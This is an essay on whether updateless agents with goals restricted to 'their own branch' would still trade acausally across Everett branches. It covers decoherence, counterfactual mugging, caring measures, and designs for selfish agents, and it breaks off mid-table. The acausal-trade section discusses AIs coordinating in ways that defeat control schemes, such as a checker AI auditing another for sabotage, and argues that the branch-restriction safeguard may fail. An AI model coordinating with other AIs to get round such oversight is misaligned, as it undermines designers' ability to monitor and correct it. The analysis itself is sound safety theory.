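# Whether caring about descendant branches leads updateless agents to coordinate across Everett branches

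## Branches, updateless choice and the argument in four premises

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics goes back to a 1957 paper by the physicist Hugh Everett. It holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of a single physical reality, so a person or machine about to watch a quantum coin toss has two futures. Decision theorists have separately studied "updateless" agents, which keep to the plan that looked best before they learned how things turned out. In a many-worlds universe, an updateless agent might give something up in the branch where it finds itself for the sake of another branch that it can neither observe nor affect. Some AI designers would like to rule that out by giving an AI goals that cover only "its own branch", but it is unclear whether this would work.

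The many-worlds interpretation is disputed. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, argues that it is simply quantum mechanics as physicists now use it. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) attacks the interpretation, partly over where its probabilities come from. The puzzle about updateless agents takes the form discussed here only if something like the branching picture is right.

### How a quantum state divides

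Physicists describe a system by its quantum state, which can be a sum of simpler states, each multiplied by a complex number called its amplitude. To get the probability of an outcome they square the size of the amplitude (the Born rule). The complication is that amplitudes add before the squaring. Take an atom that can reach a screen through either of two slits, with contributions ψ₁ and ψ₂:

|ψ₁ + ψ₂|² = |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² + (ψ₁\*ψ₂ + ψ₁ψ₂\*)

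The final bracket is the interference term. While it is nonzero, both routes affect where the atom lands, so we cannot treat them as separate courses of events.

Decoherence is the process that makes this term negligible. It happens when a system's surroundings pick up a record of what the system is doing. Blackshaw, Huggett and Ladyman (2024), in *Everettian Branching in the World and of the World*, give a model simple enough to follow by hand. A two-state quantum system, a qubit, sits at the end of a line of spins (think of tiny magnets), all pointing up. The qubit starts in a superposition of 0 and 1. In the first step it interacts with its neighbour: the value 0 flips the neighbouring spin and the value 1 leaves it alone. Then the first spin acts on the second by a similar rule, the second on the third, and so on. After three steps the whole arrangement is in the state

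|0⟩|↓↓↓↑↑…⟩ + |1⟩|↑↑↑↑↑…⟩

(leaving out a constant factor). Three spins now carry a record of the qubit's value, and someone would have to undo all three to make the two terms interfere again. That is feasible for three spins but hopeless for the air and light in a room. The record also travels at a finite speed, one site per step in the model, so branching spreads from a region and does not duplicate the whole universe at once.

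Wallace runs the same reasoning on Schrödinger's cat. An observer who would see a live cat if it were alive, and a dead one if it were dead, must end up like this when the cat starts in a superposition:

α|Alive; Sees Alive⟩ + β|Dead; Sees Dead⟩

The superposition soon spreads from the cat to its surroundings, whether or not anyone looks, until the state of the whole planet consists of two parts, called Everett branches. Each is an ordinary Earth that evolves "without reference to the other", as Wallace puts it, and nobody in either branch sees a blurred cat.

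The weight of a branch is its squared amplitude, here |α|² for the branch with the live cat and |β|² for the other. Weight plays the role of probability. Counting branches and giving each the same importance would not work, because there is no definite number of branches. A description at one scale may show 100 branches where a finer one shows 10,000, and Wallace sees no reason to expect even the ratios to stay the same across scales. "Half of the agent's futures" therefore has to mean half by weight. *Against Many Worlds* also rejects counting as a solution, and argues that many-worlds theorists still have to establish the link between amplitudes and probabilities.

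### Why nothing passes between branches

The equation that governs quantum states is linear, so it acts on each term of a sum separately. If the state is now αa + βb, it later becomes αU(a) + βU(b), where U stands for the passage of time. Whatever a machine in branch *a* does is part of how *a* develops, and *b* develops exactly as it would have if *a* had been absent. Linearity also holds in the two-slit experiment, where the two terms overlap again at the screen. Decoherence keeps the branches from overlapping again because their surroundings now differ in countless details, so no later event depends on both.

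In *Incoherent?*, Franklin (2023) states the resulting independence as a condition on prediction. If B is the large-scale state of a branch now, A is its large-scale state later, and D is the remaining detail of the quantum state, including other branches, then P(A | B and D) ≈ P(A | B). Once an observer knows B, learning about the other branches does not help to predict A. The equality is approximate because decoherence never eliminates interference completely.

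*Quantum observers can communicate across multiverse branches* (Violaris, 2026) describes a way round this in a thought experiment where an outside experimenter has complete quantum control over a sealed laboratory. An observer inside measures a qubit and splits into two versions, one in each branch, and each version writes a message on paper. The experimenter then reverses the observer's thinking until everything except the paper is as it was just after the measurement, swaps the two versions between the branches, and runs the thinking forwards again. Each version now remembers composing one message but finds the other on the desk. The whole procedure uses only ordinary linear quantum mechanics.

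But the experiment works only because no record leaks out of the laboratory. Blackshaw and colleagues hold that a system has decohered, for a given set of agents, when those agents lack the fine control over its surroundings needed to undo the entanglement. By that standard, the observer in the sealed room has not decohered for the experimenter. An AI on ordinary hardware constantly sheds heat and light into its surroundings, and nobody has the control needed to undo this, so the AI cannot reach the other branches.

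### Descendants and siblings

In *The Relativity of Branching*, Bacciagaluppi (2025) defines branching as each stage of a history having a single predecessor but possibly several different successors. The stages therefore form a tree. In Wallace's unpublished paper *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an agent at any point of such a tree has one past and many futures.

In this example, a quantum coin toss on Monday produces two branches, heads and tails, each with weight 0.5. On Tuesday, another quantum event splits the heads branch into two branches with weights 0.45 and 0.05, which sum to the original 0.5. The tails branch doesn't split again in any way that matters.

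For an agent on the trunk on Sunday, both limbs and both boughs are descendant branches, and the agent's continuation on any one of them is a successor. On Monday evening, the descendant branches of the successor on the left limb are the two boughs. The right limb is now a sibling branch, which shares a past with the successor's own branch but has already separated from it.

On Sunday the agent could still help the right limb, for example by locking money in a safe that both successors would later open. By Monday evening the left-hand successor can no longer affect the right limb, although nothing about that limb has changed. But both successors inherited the agent's pre-split state, which consists of the beliefs, goals and way of deciding it had on Sunday.

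When a successor looks at the coin, it learns which branch it is on. It already knew that both outcomes would occur. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) suggests treating facts of this sort as indexical, like facts about where one is or what time it is. A goal can also be indexical, if its content depends on who, when or where the agent is, as with "Make this branch go well".

### Updateless choice

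The standard test case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). A predictor called Omega, which never lies or errs, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns all this only after the coin has landed tails, and the question is whether it should pay.

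Nesov specifies a deterministic coin, so it lands the same way in nearly all branches by weight, and almost nobody receives the $10,000. With a quantum coin, both outcomes occur. In the tails branch, Omega asks the agent for $100. In the heads branch, Omega examines the agent (its program, for example), works out whether it would have paid if asked, and gives it the $10,000 only if so. No signal passes between the branches. Omega can predict the tails successor's choice because that successor inherited the same decision procedure that Omega examines in the heads branch.

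A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each observation it might make. Only two policies matter here, paying on tails and refusing on tails. Before the split, with each limb at its weight of 0.5, they are worth

paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

After the toss, an agent in the tails branch faces a different comparison. Paying costs $100, refusing costs nothing, and no choice the agent makes now will bring any of the $10,000 into its branch. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives the heads branch half the weight and the second gives it none.

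An agent with advance notice could commit itself to paying. Nesov mentions a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down, so that even a tails successor who cares only about its own money will pay. In the story there is no time for a contract. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the policy that was best from the earlier standpoint, even after it learns which branch it is in. Wei Dai invented updateless decision theory and set it out in 2009. The community wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as judged by its prior beliefs.

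*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates two changes that an ordinary decision-maker would have to make to become updateless. It would have to choose among policies instead of single acts, and it would have to stop conditioning that choice on what it has observed. Both changes are necessary. If the tails successor makes only the first, it compares the two policies with heads at probability zero, so paying is worth −$100, refusing is worth $0, and it refuses. An updateless agent still looks at the coin, because it couldn't otherwise follow the rule "pay on tails". It uses what it sees to find out which part of the policy applies, but still includes the heads branch when it calculates the policy's expected value.

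The same structure appears in more realistic cases than Omega's. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it. If she always shows low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is high, so the Alice who draws low has to hide her card for the sake of the Alice who might have drawn high, even though showing it can look harmless. Blackmail is similar. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a blackmailer who can predict its victims targets those who would pay, which makes refusing the better policy, even though an agent already facing the threat may find paying cheaper.

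*Embedded Agency* cautions that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. The mugging comes close to this limit because Nesov's agent had never heard of Omega before the coin landed. To apply the theory, one has to assume that the agent's earlier beliefs gave an offer of this kind enough weight to rank the two policies.

### Acausal trade and the restricted goal

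In the mugging, one agent in effect bargains with itself across two possible outcomes. Acausal trade extends this to agents who may have little in common. According to the wiki entry *Acausal Trade*, two agents trade acausally when each benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even though they may be unable to communicate with or affect each other. The entry lists agents in separate parts of an Everett multiverse as one case where interaction may be impossible in principle.

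The idea grew out of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, which he called superrationality. Acausal traders don't need to be alike or want the same things, but each must predict the other well enough and make its help conditional on expecting the other to help.

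The entry's toy example carries over fairly easily to branches. One AI has projects that mainly need time, and another has projects that mainly need space. Suppose the first comes to power on a branch with plenty of space but little time, and the second on a branch with plenty of time but little space. Each can do little for its own projects but a great deal for the other's. If each spends its resources on the other's projects, both get more of what they value, summed over the two branches. Nobody enforces the deal, but each has a reason to keep it, because a partner that can predict cooperation can also predict a last-minute change of heart, and will then do nothing in return.

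Designers may have good reason not to want AIs to coordinate in this way. Armstrong (2015), in *Acausal trade barriers*, points out that many of his own ideas for controlling AIs need the AIs to be antagonistic towards one another, or at least towards hypothetical other AIs. For example, an AI that checks another's work for sabotage is useful only while the two are not on the same side. Acausal trade could undermine that antagonism, and designers can't prevent it by cutting a communication channel. Armstrong's post does not discuss quantum branches, but the worry applies to them at least as strongly, because when an AI spends resources in this branch to benefit another branch, its designers can neither observe the benefit nor negotiate over the spending.

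Designers can't prevent coordination between branches by closing a communication channel, because there isn't one, but they can still change the AI's goal. A branch-restricted goal counts only what happens in the agent's own branch. A trading partner in another branch can supply things only in that branch, so an AI that values nothing there has nothing to gain from trading and no reason to offer anything in return.

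### The argument

According to the argument in four premises, this safeguard does not work. The argument is easiest to follow for an AI that is still on the trunk, has a branch-restricted goal, and will later face a deal like Omega's that depends on a quantum coin toss.

1. *The agent values what happens in all its descendant branches.* On Sunday the AI cares how things go on the heads limb and on the tails limb, since both are its future. (How it should balance them against each other is a further question, and there are several theories.)

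2. *Its successors keep choosing by the pre-split standpoint.* On Monday evening the tails successor knows where it is, and still ranks policies as the AI on the trunk did, with both limbs in the sum.

3. *From that standpoint, some policy that spends in one branch for the sake of another scores higher than the policies that do not.* With Omega's terms it scores $4,950 against $0.

4. *A branch-restricted goal does not change this.* When the AI on the trunk applies the words "this branch" to its situation, they take in everything that grows out of the trunk, so premises 1 to 3 hold for it as they would for an AI with no restriction. (The words have other readings too.)

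Therefore the restriction fails to block trade.

Premises 1 and 3 imply that the spending policy is best by the standards of the AI on the trunk. Premise 2 implies that its successor on the tails limb still follows that policy after the split, and so pays when Omega asks. Premise 4 extends this result to the AI whose goal was supposed to prevent it. Its designer, watching on the tails limb, sees an AI that was instructed to care only about this branch pay $100 and get nothing in return.

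The designer pictured an AI already in one branch, considering a sibling branch in which it has no stake. The argument starts earlier, before the two branches split, when the sibling was still one of the AI's descendants.

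## What it means to care about descendant branches

People usually care about their own future and assume they have only one. Premise 1 extends this concern to every branch that descends from the agent's present branch. Several philosophers who take many-worlds quantum mechanics seriously (Everettians) argue this extension is smaller than it looks.

### From one future self to many

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, considers the objection that when an Everettian bets on a quantum measurement, the winnings go to future copies of the gambler and not to the gambler. Wallace replies that ordinary betting is no different. No soul passes from today's gambler to tomorrow's winner, and they count as the same person only because the right causal and structural relations connect them. In a branching universe, every successor stands in those relations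 to the person before the split. Wallace sees no reason why having several future selves should make any of them matter less.

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, reaches the same conclusion from the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is the existence of later people suitably connected to the person one is now. If so, caring about one's future has always meant caring about whoever has that connection, and after a quantum measurement several people will have it. The argument assumes that the physical and psychological facts leave no further question about which successor is really the original. Anyone who believes in an indivisible self, which can follow only one branch, will reject it.

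But Premise 1 doesn't have to rest on self-interest. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, points out that decision theory has never required an agent to care about itself, or even to be alive when the outcomes occur. Someone on their deathbed can make choices for the sake of a child's happiness. An AI whose goal is to keep a hospital supplied with power needn't think of its successors as itself. If it wants the hospital to have power tomorrow, and each descendant branch will have a hospital, it would need a reason to leave any of them out.

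### How much each branch counts

An agent who cares about every successor still needs a way to trade one off against another. In Greaves's example, she can sign a form before a quantum measurement with two outcomes, spin-up and spin-down. If she signs, her spin-up successor will be force-fed olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything.

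Her solution is a "caring measure", a set of numbers that add up to one and state how much she cares about each successor. She proposes that these numbers should match the branch weights. A policy is then worth

V(policy) = Σᵢ wᵢ · u(branch i)

The sum runs over the agent's descendant branches. wᵢ is the weight of branch *i* divided by the weight of the agent's present branch, and u(branch *i*) is how good things are in that branch under the policy, by the agent's own standards. Suppose chocolate is worth 1, nothing 0, and olives −1, and the spin-down branch has weight 0.6. Signing is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, so Greaves should sign.

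This has the same form as the textbook formula for expected utility, but the numbers measure how much Greaves cares about each branch rather than how uncertain she is. She knows that one successor will eat olives and another will eat chocolate, and she signs because she cares more about the one with the chocolate. We could measure how much more from her bets. If she cares about the spin-down branch to degree 0.6, she should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar there and nothing in the other branch.

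Wallace tries to prove that a rational agent must care about branches in proportion to their weights. Suppose a measurement has two equally weighted outcomes, plus and minus. Bet A pays a prize on plus, and bet B pays the same prize on minus. If each successor then destroys its record of the outcome and keeps only what it won, both bets lead to the same physical state, with half the weight on a branch with the prize and half on a branch without it. The agent therefore has no grounds for preferring either bet when the records are destroyed. The successors don't mind losing the records, and Wallace's axioms require the agent to go along with their preferences here, so it must also be indifferent between A and B when the records are kept. This means that it gives plus and minus equal importance.

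For unequal weights, Wallace divides the heavier branch. If the prize branch has weight 2/3, a further measurement, whose result nobody cares about, splits it into two branches of weight 1/3 each. The bet is then equivalent to one with three equal branches, two of which contain the prize, so the prize must count for two-thirds of its full value.

Greaves doubted an earlier form of this proof because it assumed that agents don't care how an apparatus carries out a measurement. An agent that counts its successors would care, since different methods produce different numbers of them. She was willing instead to accept weighting by squared amplitude as a basic principle of rationality. Wallace's 2009 version derives the disputed assumption from other axioms, including one that agents don't care about branching as such.

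Counting branches conflicts with that axiom. If a prize of $600 goes to the spin-up successor, an agent that counts branches will value the bet at $300. If the spin-up successor then makes a second, irrelevant measurement, two of the three resulting branches contain the prize, and the value rises to $400. Khawaja nevertheless defends a form of counting in *Conquering Mount Everett*, in which the agent counts the branches that exist when it observes the result. Under this rule, an agent that keeps its eyes closed until after the second measurement should give spin-up a probability of 2/3, whatever the amplitudes. The rule is mainly about belief. If it also applied to concern, it would change the numbers wᵢ, but every descendant branch would still count for something, which is all premise 1 requires.

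An agent that cares about its descendant branches must also decide whether to count those in which it has no successor. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* discusses "quantum Russian roulette", where the player dies instantly in some branches and survives in the others. Suppose the survivors also win a prize, and their branches have a total weight of 0.1. A player who counts only branches with a living successor will treat the prize as certain, while one who counts all descendant branches will give death a weight of 0.9. The philosopher David Papineau prefers to count them all, and points out that people reasonably care about things they won't experience, such as what happens to their garden after they die. The paper defends the survivors-only rule, but only for value that comes from personal experience. The AI that looks after the hospital values something beyond its own experience,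 so it should include the branches where someone has switched it off.

### Having one future and not knowing which

In his 2005 paper on branching universes, Wallace also described a different attitude, subjective uncertainty, which he defended at the time. On this view, an agent about to split should feel as people do when they know that one of several things will happen but not which. Greaves recounts Simon Saunders's earlier argument for this by elimination. Before the measurement, Alice could expect to see nothing, both results or just one. She can rule out seeing nothing, because having two successors can't amount to oblivion, and seeing both, because no successor does. So she should expect to see one result, without knowing which.

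Greaves replies that Alice has nothing left to be uncertain about. Alice knows that she will see both spin-up and spin-down, each through a different successor. To be uncertain, she would have to be ignorant of some fact, and there is no fact about which one of the two results she will see, because she has more than one successor.

Wilson (2013), in *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, restores the uncertainty by treating each Everett world as a complete history from beginning to end, a view he calls indexicalism. Two worlds that differ only after Monday's coin toss have exactly similar but distinct Sundays, with a different agent in each. Each agent therefore has a single future, but it can't tell which one, because many worlds match its own perfectly up to the toss. The word "actual" works like "here", so each world is actual for its own inhabitants. Wilson argues that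 the mathematics of quantum theory allows both this picture and the usual one, where the branches share a past.

On Sunday, an agent that weights outcomes by squared amplitude will make the same choices whether the weights measure concern or uncertainty. The views differ in what they imply for the tails successor on Monday evening. If Greaves is right, the heads branch was part of the agent's future, and someone it cared about is living there now. Under subjective uncertainty, heads is the result the agent thought it might see but didn't. For Wilson, the heads branch was never in this agent's future. He writes that we care about whether a reward is actual, and a reward in another world isn't actual.

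Taken literally, indexicalism makes premise 1 false. The agent values one future and takes many into account only because it doesn't know which is its own. This needn't defeat the argument, since the $4,950 that favoured paying Omega comes from Sunday's weights, whatever they measure. Nesov's original story used a deterministic coin, so it had no second future either. But indexicalism makes it harder to explain why the tails successor should pay, because on Wilson's view the $100 helps a different agent with a similar past, whereas on Greaves's it helps a successor that the agent cared about on Sunday.

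### Is the weighted sum compulsory?

Price agrees that an Everettian's decisions affect many real people in many branches, but he denies that rationality requires the agent to maximise a weighted sum. In ordinary decisions only one outcome will be real, and probabilities express doubt about which. If all the outcomes are real, an agent can have preferences about the whole spread of branches. Wanting the highest weighted sum is one such preference. Price argues that rationality concerns how agents act on their preferences, so it can't require them to have this one.

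Price illustrates the point with a shark attack at Bondi Beach. The shark bites off his right leg, and a hospital offers to make a copy of his left one as a replacement. He accepts, since the risks are small. Then he learns that the surgeons will really copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up without any legs. He is now much less happy, and it doesn't help to hear that the copy is in another branch with very low weight. People ignore small risks because the bad outcome probably won't happen, but here it certainly will.

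Price suggests that an Everettian agent might borrow from theories of distributive justice. For example, the agent might reject any option that lets a descendant fall below some minimum in order to give the others a modest benefit.

According to Price, Greaves replied at a 2007 meeting that distributive justice is about different people, whereas all the beneficiaries of an Everettian's choice are "me". Price answers that the only "me" who matters in decision theory is the one making the choice, and that this person can care about how benefits are distributed among successors, just as a parent can with children. A parent might leave $1,000 to each of seven children rather than $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh, even though no child gains from the equal division.

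Wallace replies that the utility function can capture most of what Price wants. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1, a modest one 0 and a disaster −1,000,000. The agent will then trade the modest outcome for a gamble between the good one and the disaster only if the disaster's weight is below about one in a million. If Price wants to forbid the gamble however small the disaster's weight, he violates an axiom that sufficiently small changes in the available options shouldn't reverse a preference. Wallace thinks the physical case for that axiom is very strong, because no real agent can make infinitely fine distinctions.

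This works well for an aversion to disasters but less well for a preference for equality, where the value of what one successor gets depends on what the others get. To fit that preference into the formula, u(branch *i*) would have to depend on events outside branch *i*. Wallace allows some redescription of this kind, but he admits that decision theory couldn't be applied if the value of every reward depended on how it came about.

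Price's objection doesn't undermine premise 1, since his agent cares about all its descendants and is especially unwilling to ignore the low-weight branches. It is a stronger challenge to the calculation behind premise 3, because an agent that wants above all for at least one branch to succeed, for instance, will rank policies differently from one that maximises the sum. Omega's offer may still appeal to such an agent, since Price himself thinks that an Everettian might like lotteries in which most descendants make a trivial sacrifice so that one can win the jackpot.

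A preference for variety raises another problem. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined a student who prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in some branches and history in others. A quantum coin toss can arrange this. Wallace asks what stops the history student from switching to physics, since the switch wouldn't hurt the counterpart who is already studying it. If the student would switch, they won't follow the plan they made before the toss. If not, "history as a result of the toss" must be worth more to the student than plain history, and the formula can treat it as a separate reward.

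*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports that Tim Maudlin used the example of a similar student to argue against Wallace's axioms in 2014. The paper objects that each successor still misses out on one of the subjects. That is true, but the student may know this before the toss and want the variety anyway. The plan will then succeed only if the history student sticks to history for the sake of a variety that no single successor can enjoy.

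### What changes at the split

In the running example, let H₁ and H₂ be the heavier and the lighter of the two branches into which the heads branch divides on Tuesday. If the agent cares about its descendants in proportion to their weight, the formula gives:

- on Sunday, V = 0.5 · u(tails) + 0.45 · u(H₁) + 0.05 · u(H₂)
- on Monday evening in the heads branch, V = 0.9 · u(H₁) + 0.1 · u(H₂)
- on Monday evening in the tails branch, V = u(tails)

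In the heads branch, the weights have doubled because each is now divided by 0.5. In the tails branch, H₁ and H₂ have dropped out because the sum covers only descendants of the agent's current branch, and the heads branch is now a sibling.

Greaves's account of personal identity has the same asymmetry. Each of Alice's two successors bears the relation of identity over time to the Alice who made the measurement, but they don't bear it to each other. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports how the physicist Sean Carroll applies this to money. In his view, someone who has just lost a dollar on a 50-50 bet has little reason to be happy that the bettor's successor in another branch has won a million, because the two are now different people and one's gains don't make up for the other's losses.

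The argument for premise 1 gives agents a reason to care about later people who are suitably connected to them. It does not give the tails successor a reason to care about the heads branch. Similarly, it would give a grandmother a reason to care about all her grandchildren without giving the grandchildren a reason to care about their cousins.

A further question is whether the tails successor inherited the concern that the agent had on Sunday. Price discusses a man who is trying to make a group of children happy and learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. If he keeps his concern for the whole group, it makes no difference which child he becomes. Price thinks that if the man instead takes on that child's preferences, he hasn't survived in the sense that matters for his decision. Price likewise concludes that a successor who cares only about its own branch is "no longer the me that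 matters".

But such a successor might not think that its concerns have changed. On Sunday the agent cared about "my descendants", and on Monday evening the tails successor still does, but the phrase now refers to fewer branches. An agent whose Sunday goal was "the descendants of the agent as it was on Sunday" would still care about both the heads and tails branches.

### Four attitudes

An agent that cares about its descendant branches could therefore have any of several underlying attitudes, which come apart once the branches have split.

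An agent might care about all the branches that descend from a fixed past moment, such as noon on Sunday. It will then always care about both the heads and the tails branches of a later coin toss, whichever one it ends up in. It will not care about a branch that split off on Saturday, even if that branch contains an almost identical agent.

An agent might care only about its own future, meaning the branches that descend from the point it has reached. After each split, it would then stop caring about the branches it is not in.

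The agent might care about copies of itself anywhere. In that case a shared past is irrelevant, and the near-copy in Saturday's branch counts as much as the sibling in the heads branch. This kind of concern can fade, because two successors that are almost identical on Monday evening may have little in common after ten years of different work.

Or it might care about everyone, including people in branches where no version of the agent ever existed. Wilson describes an objection that pushes in the direction of the last two attitudes. Suppose God offers to create copies of our solar system in distant parts of the universe. Many theories of population ethics imply that we have reason to accept, as long as the inhabitants would be reasonably happy. It isn't obvious why duplicates in other branches should matter any less than duplicates in distant space. (Wilson's own answer is that other branches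 are alternative possibilities, and so nobody in them is actual from where we stand.)

The table shows which branches matter to an agent with each attitude. The last three columns give the view from the tails branch on Monday evening.

| Agent cares about | Heads branch, on Sunday | Heads branch, after the split | Branch that split off on Saturday, with a near-copy | Branch with people but no copy |
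|---|---|---|---|---|
| All descendants of Sunday noon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Its own future only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copies of itself anywhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four attitudes satisfy premise 1 on Sunday. If a designer tested an AI then by offering it trade-offs between the heads and tails branches, the AI might make the same choices whichever attitude it had, so the designer could not tell which one it was. The arguments of Wallace and Greaves don't settle the matter either. They start from ordinary concern for one's own future, the only attitude in the table under which the tails successor no longer has any stake in the heads branch.

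## Whether successors keep the pre-split standpoint

Premise 2 requires the tails successor to rank policies on Monday evening as the agent ranked them on Sunday. Updateless choice does not guarantee this, because the instruction not to update concerns only beliefs, and a standpoint also includes goals.

### Beliefs and goals can change separately

Suppose the agent's goal is "money for me and whoever I become". Before the split, this covers both branches, but for the tails successor it no longer covers the heads branch. An updateless agent ignores the coin's result when it compares policies, but the tails successor's goal still leaves out the heads branch.

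Let the tails successor consider Omega's offer with Sunday's weights, but count only the money in its own future:

paying: 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50

The successor gives the heads branch half the weight but doesn't value the $10,000 there, so paying is worth less to it than refusing, which is still worth $0. It therefore refuses. It calculates the original value of $4,950 for paying only if it keeps both Sunday's goal and Sunday's weights.

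In a many-worlds universe, the goal matters more than the belief. When a coin has only one outcome, an agent that sees tails has a good reason to disregard heads, which is that heads didn't happen. After a quantum toss both branches are real, and finding out which one you are in is no evidence against the other. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests that an agent built to maximise revenue in its own timeline will refuse Omega, while one built to maximise revenue across all its copies in the multiverse will pay. (Another commenter replies that the wider goal doesn't help if the bet depends on a distant digit of pi, which is the same in every branch.)

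An agent with the wider goal could update on which branch it is in and still pay if it follows evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what the agent should expect to be true if it acts that way. A successor that pays should expect that Omega predicted this and that the heads successor has $10,000. Under causal decision theory, which counts only an act's effects, the same successor would refuse because nothing it does now can affect the heads branch.

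### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai wanted to understand how an agent could care about itself more than about others at all. He describes three designs.

In one case, the agent's goal concerns its own perceptions, as with AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a learning agent that tries to maximise the reward signal it receives. The comments include a simplified version that initially assigns probability 0.5 to each of two environments, one where Omega's coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. Once it learns that the coin landed tails, it assigns probability 1 to the tails environment and refuses to pay.

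Another design gives the agent a goal about the world that later observations can't change. The goal includes a detailed description of the agent, written when its makers created it. If they wrote the description on Sunday, it fits both of Monday's successors equally well, so each will favour itself over strangers but not over the other. Wei Dai notes that humans can't work this way, because nobody is born with a detailed self-description. A commenter replies that a brain might need only a pointer to itself, much as a numeric address in a computer's files finds the right data as long as it stays on that computer. But a pointer makes the agent's goal indexical, just as each copy of the address would refer to the files on its own machine if someone duplicated the whole computer.

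The agent in the remaining design starts out caring about everyone, but with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Wei Dai specifies it as a variant of updateless decision theory, so its goal changes but the beliefs it uses to rank policies don't. It still refuses to pay, based on the same calculation that gave −$50.

Only the agent with the built-in description is reflectively consistent, meaning that it wouldn't want to change its own design. The other two would refuse Omega, although an agent that saw the offer coming would want to make sure its successors paid. Wei Dai expects an AI with a narrowing goal to "freeze" it, replacing it with a permanent copy of its current version. If the agent freezes its goal on Sunday, its tails successor will still care about the heads branch on Monday and will pay, as long as it is also updateless. If the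 goal is frozen only after the tails successor has seen the coin, it will permanently leave out the heads branch.

Alternatively, a successor could restore its earlier values. Wei Dai observes that humans judge their way of deciding by philosophical argument as well as by its own standards. They might conclude that they were wrong to let their values narrow and should restore an earlier version. A tails successor that restored its Sunday values would pay Omega. But it is hard to see why it should stop at Sunday, and an agent that restores its values from before its first observation will care about everyone and no longer be selfish. The successor's current goal also gives it no reason to restore earlier values, since by that goal the only effect is to lose $100.

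Wei Dai doesn't choose between freezing and rewinding. He also mentions a third possibility, that someone might keep an unstable way of deciding because they value not having an alien one.

### One unit for me or two for the other copy

In the comments, Wei Dai gives a simpler case for readers who aren't convinced by Omega. A machine is about to copy you. Afterwards, one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand you care about both copies equally, so you give each a weight of one half:

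keep one unit: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

give two units: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1

You therefore want the chooser to give. But if the chooser is also an egoist, it will keep the unit, because giving would leave it with nothing. An egoist who foresees this would want to become a different kind of agent before the copying.

The two calculations differ only in whose pleasure counts, so a rule against updating on evidence wouldn't resolve the conflict. The case involves no coin or predictor, and the chooser is certain that the other copy exists.

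The case doesn't carry over directly to branches, because copies in one world can affect each other. The chooser hands the two units to someone in the same world, and the copies could also sign a contract, return favours or retaliate. A tails successor can do none of this with the heads successor. A sacrifice in the tails branch does good only if something in the heads branch, such as Omega, predicts it and responds. The tails successor must also treat its choice as relevant to that prediction, an assumption that the copying case doesn't need. Since neither successor can reward or punish the other, anything that holds the tails successor to Sunday's plan must already be part of that successor when the branches separate.

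### Adding up every position

An indexically selfish agent could prevent the conflict by committing in advance to a goal that treats all its possible positions alike. Let w be a complete history of the world, and let u(w, i) be how good that history is for the agent if it turns out to be the one at position i. The agent replaces u with

u′(w) = Σᵢ u(w, i)

In the copying case, the positions are the two copies. u′ is 1 + 0 = 1 if the chooser keeps its unit and 0 + 2 = 2 if it gives the unit away. Both copies can calculate these values and will get the same answer, because u′ depends only on w, which doesn't change when a copy learns which one it is.

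The sum over branches needs weights. Suppose the coin is biased so that the heads branch has a weight of 0.005 and the tails branch 0.995. With Omega's usual terms, an unweighted sum gives $10,000 − $100 = $9,900 in favour of paying. The weighted sum gives 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50, so an agent that cares about branches in proportion to their weights should refuse to pay.

An agent that adopts u′ gives up the kind of selfishness it started with, because it will sacrifice itself for someone who occupies another position on its list. A person with selfish values might reasonably want to think for a long time before making such a change permanent, and people currently can't reliably bind themselves this way. The list also depends on when the agent draws it up. On Sunday it includes the heads and tails successors. If the tails successor adopts the same formula on Monday evening,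 but counts only positions it might still occupy, the heads successor won't be on the list and u′ will favour refusing Omega.

### Selfish agents who don't know which one they are

Selfish copies come into conflict when they know their positions. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) examines what they do before they know them. In one version of its problem, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms if it lands tails. Without knowing the result, each person may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Identical people in identical rooms will make the same decision. The problem is to find the highest price £x that they should accept.

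To compare different kinds of selfishness, Armstrong labels the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, the machine is equally likely to create either. The table gives the value Sleeping Beauty would place on buying the coupon under each of four goals.

| What happened | Probability | Total for all copies | Average for all copies | Selfish, identity is physical | Selfish, identity is psychological |
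|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
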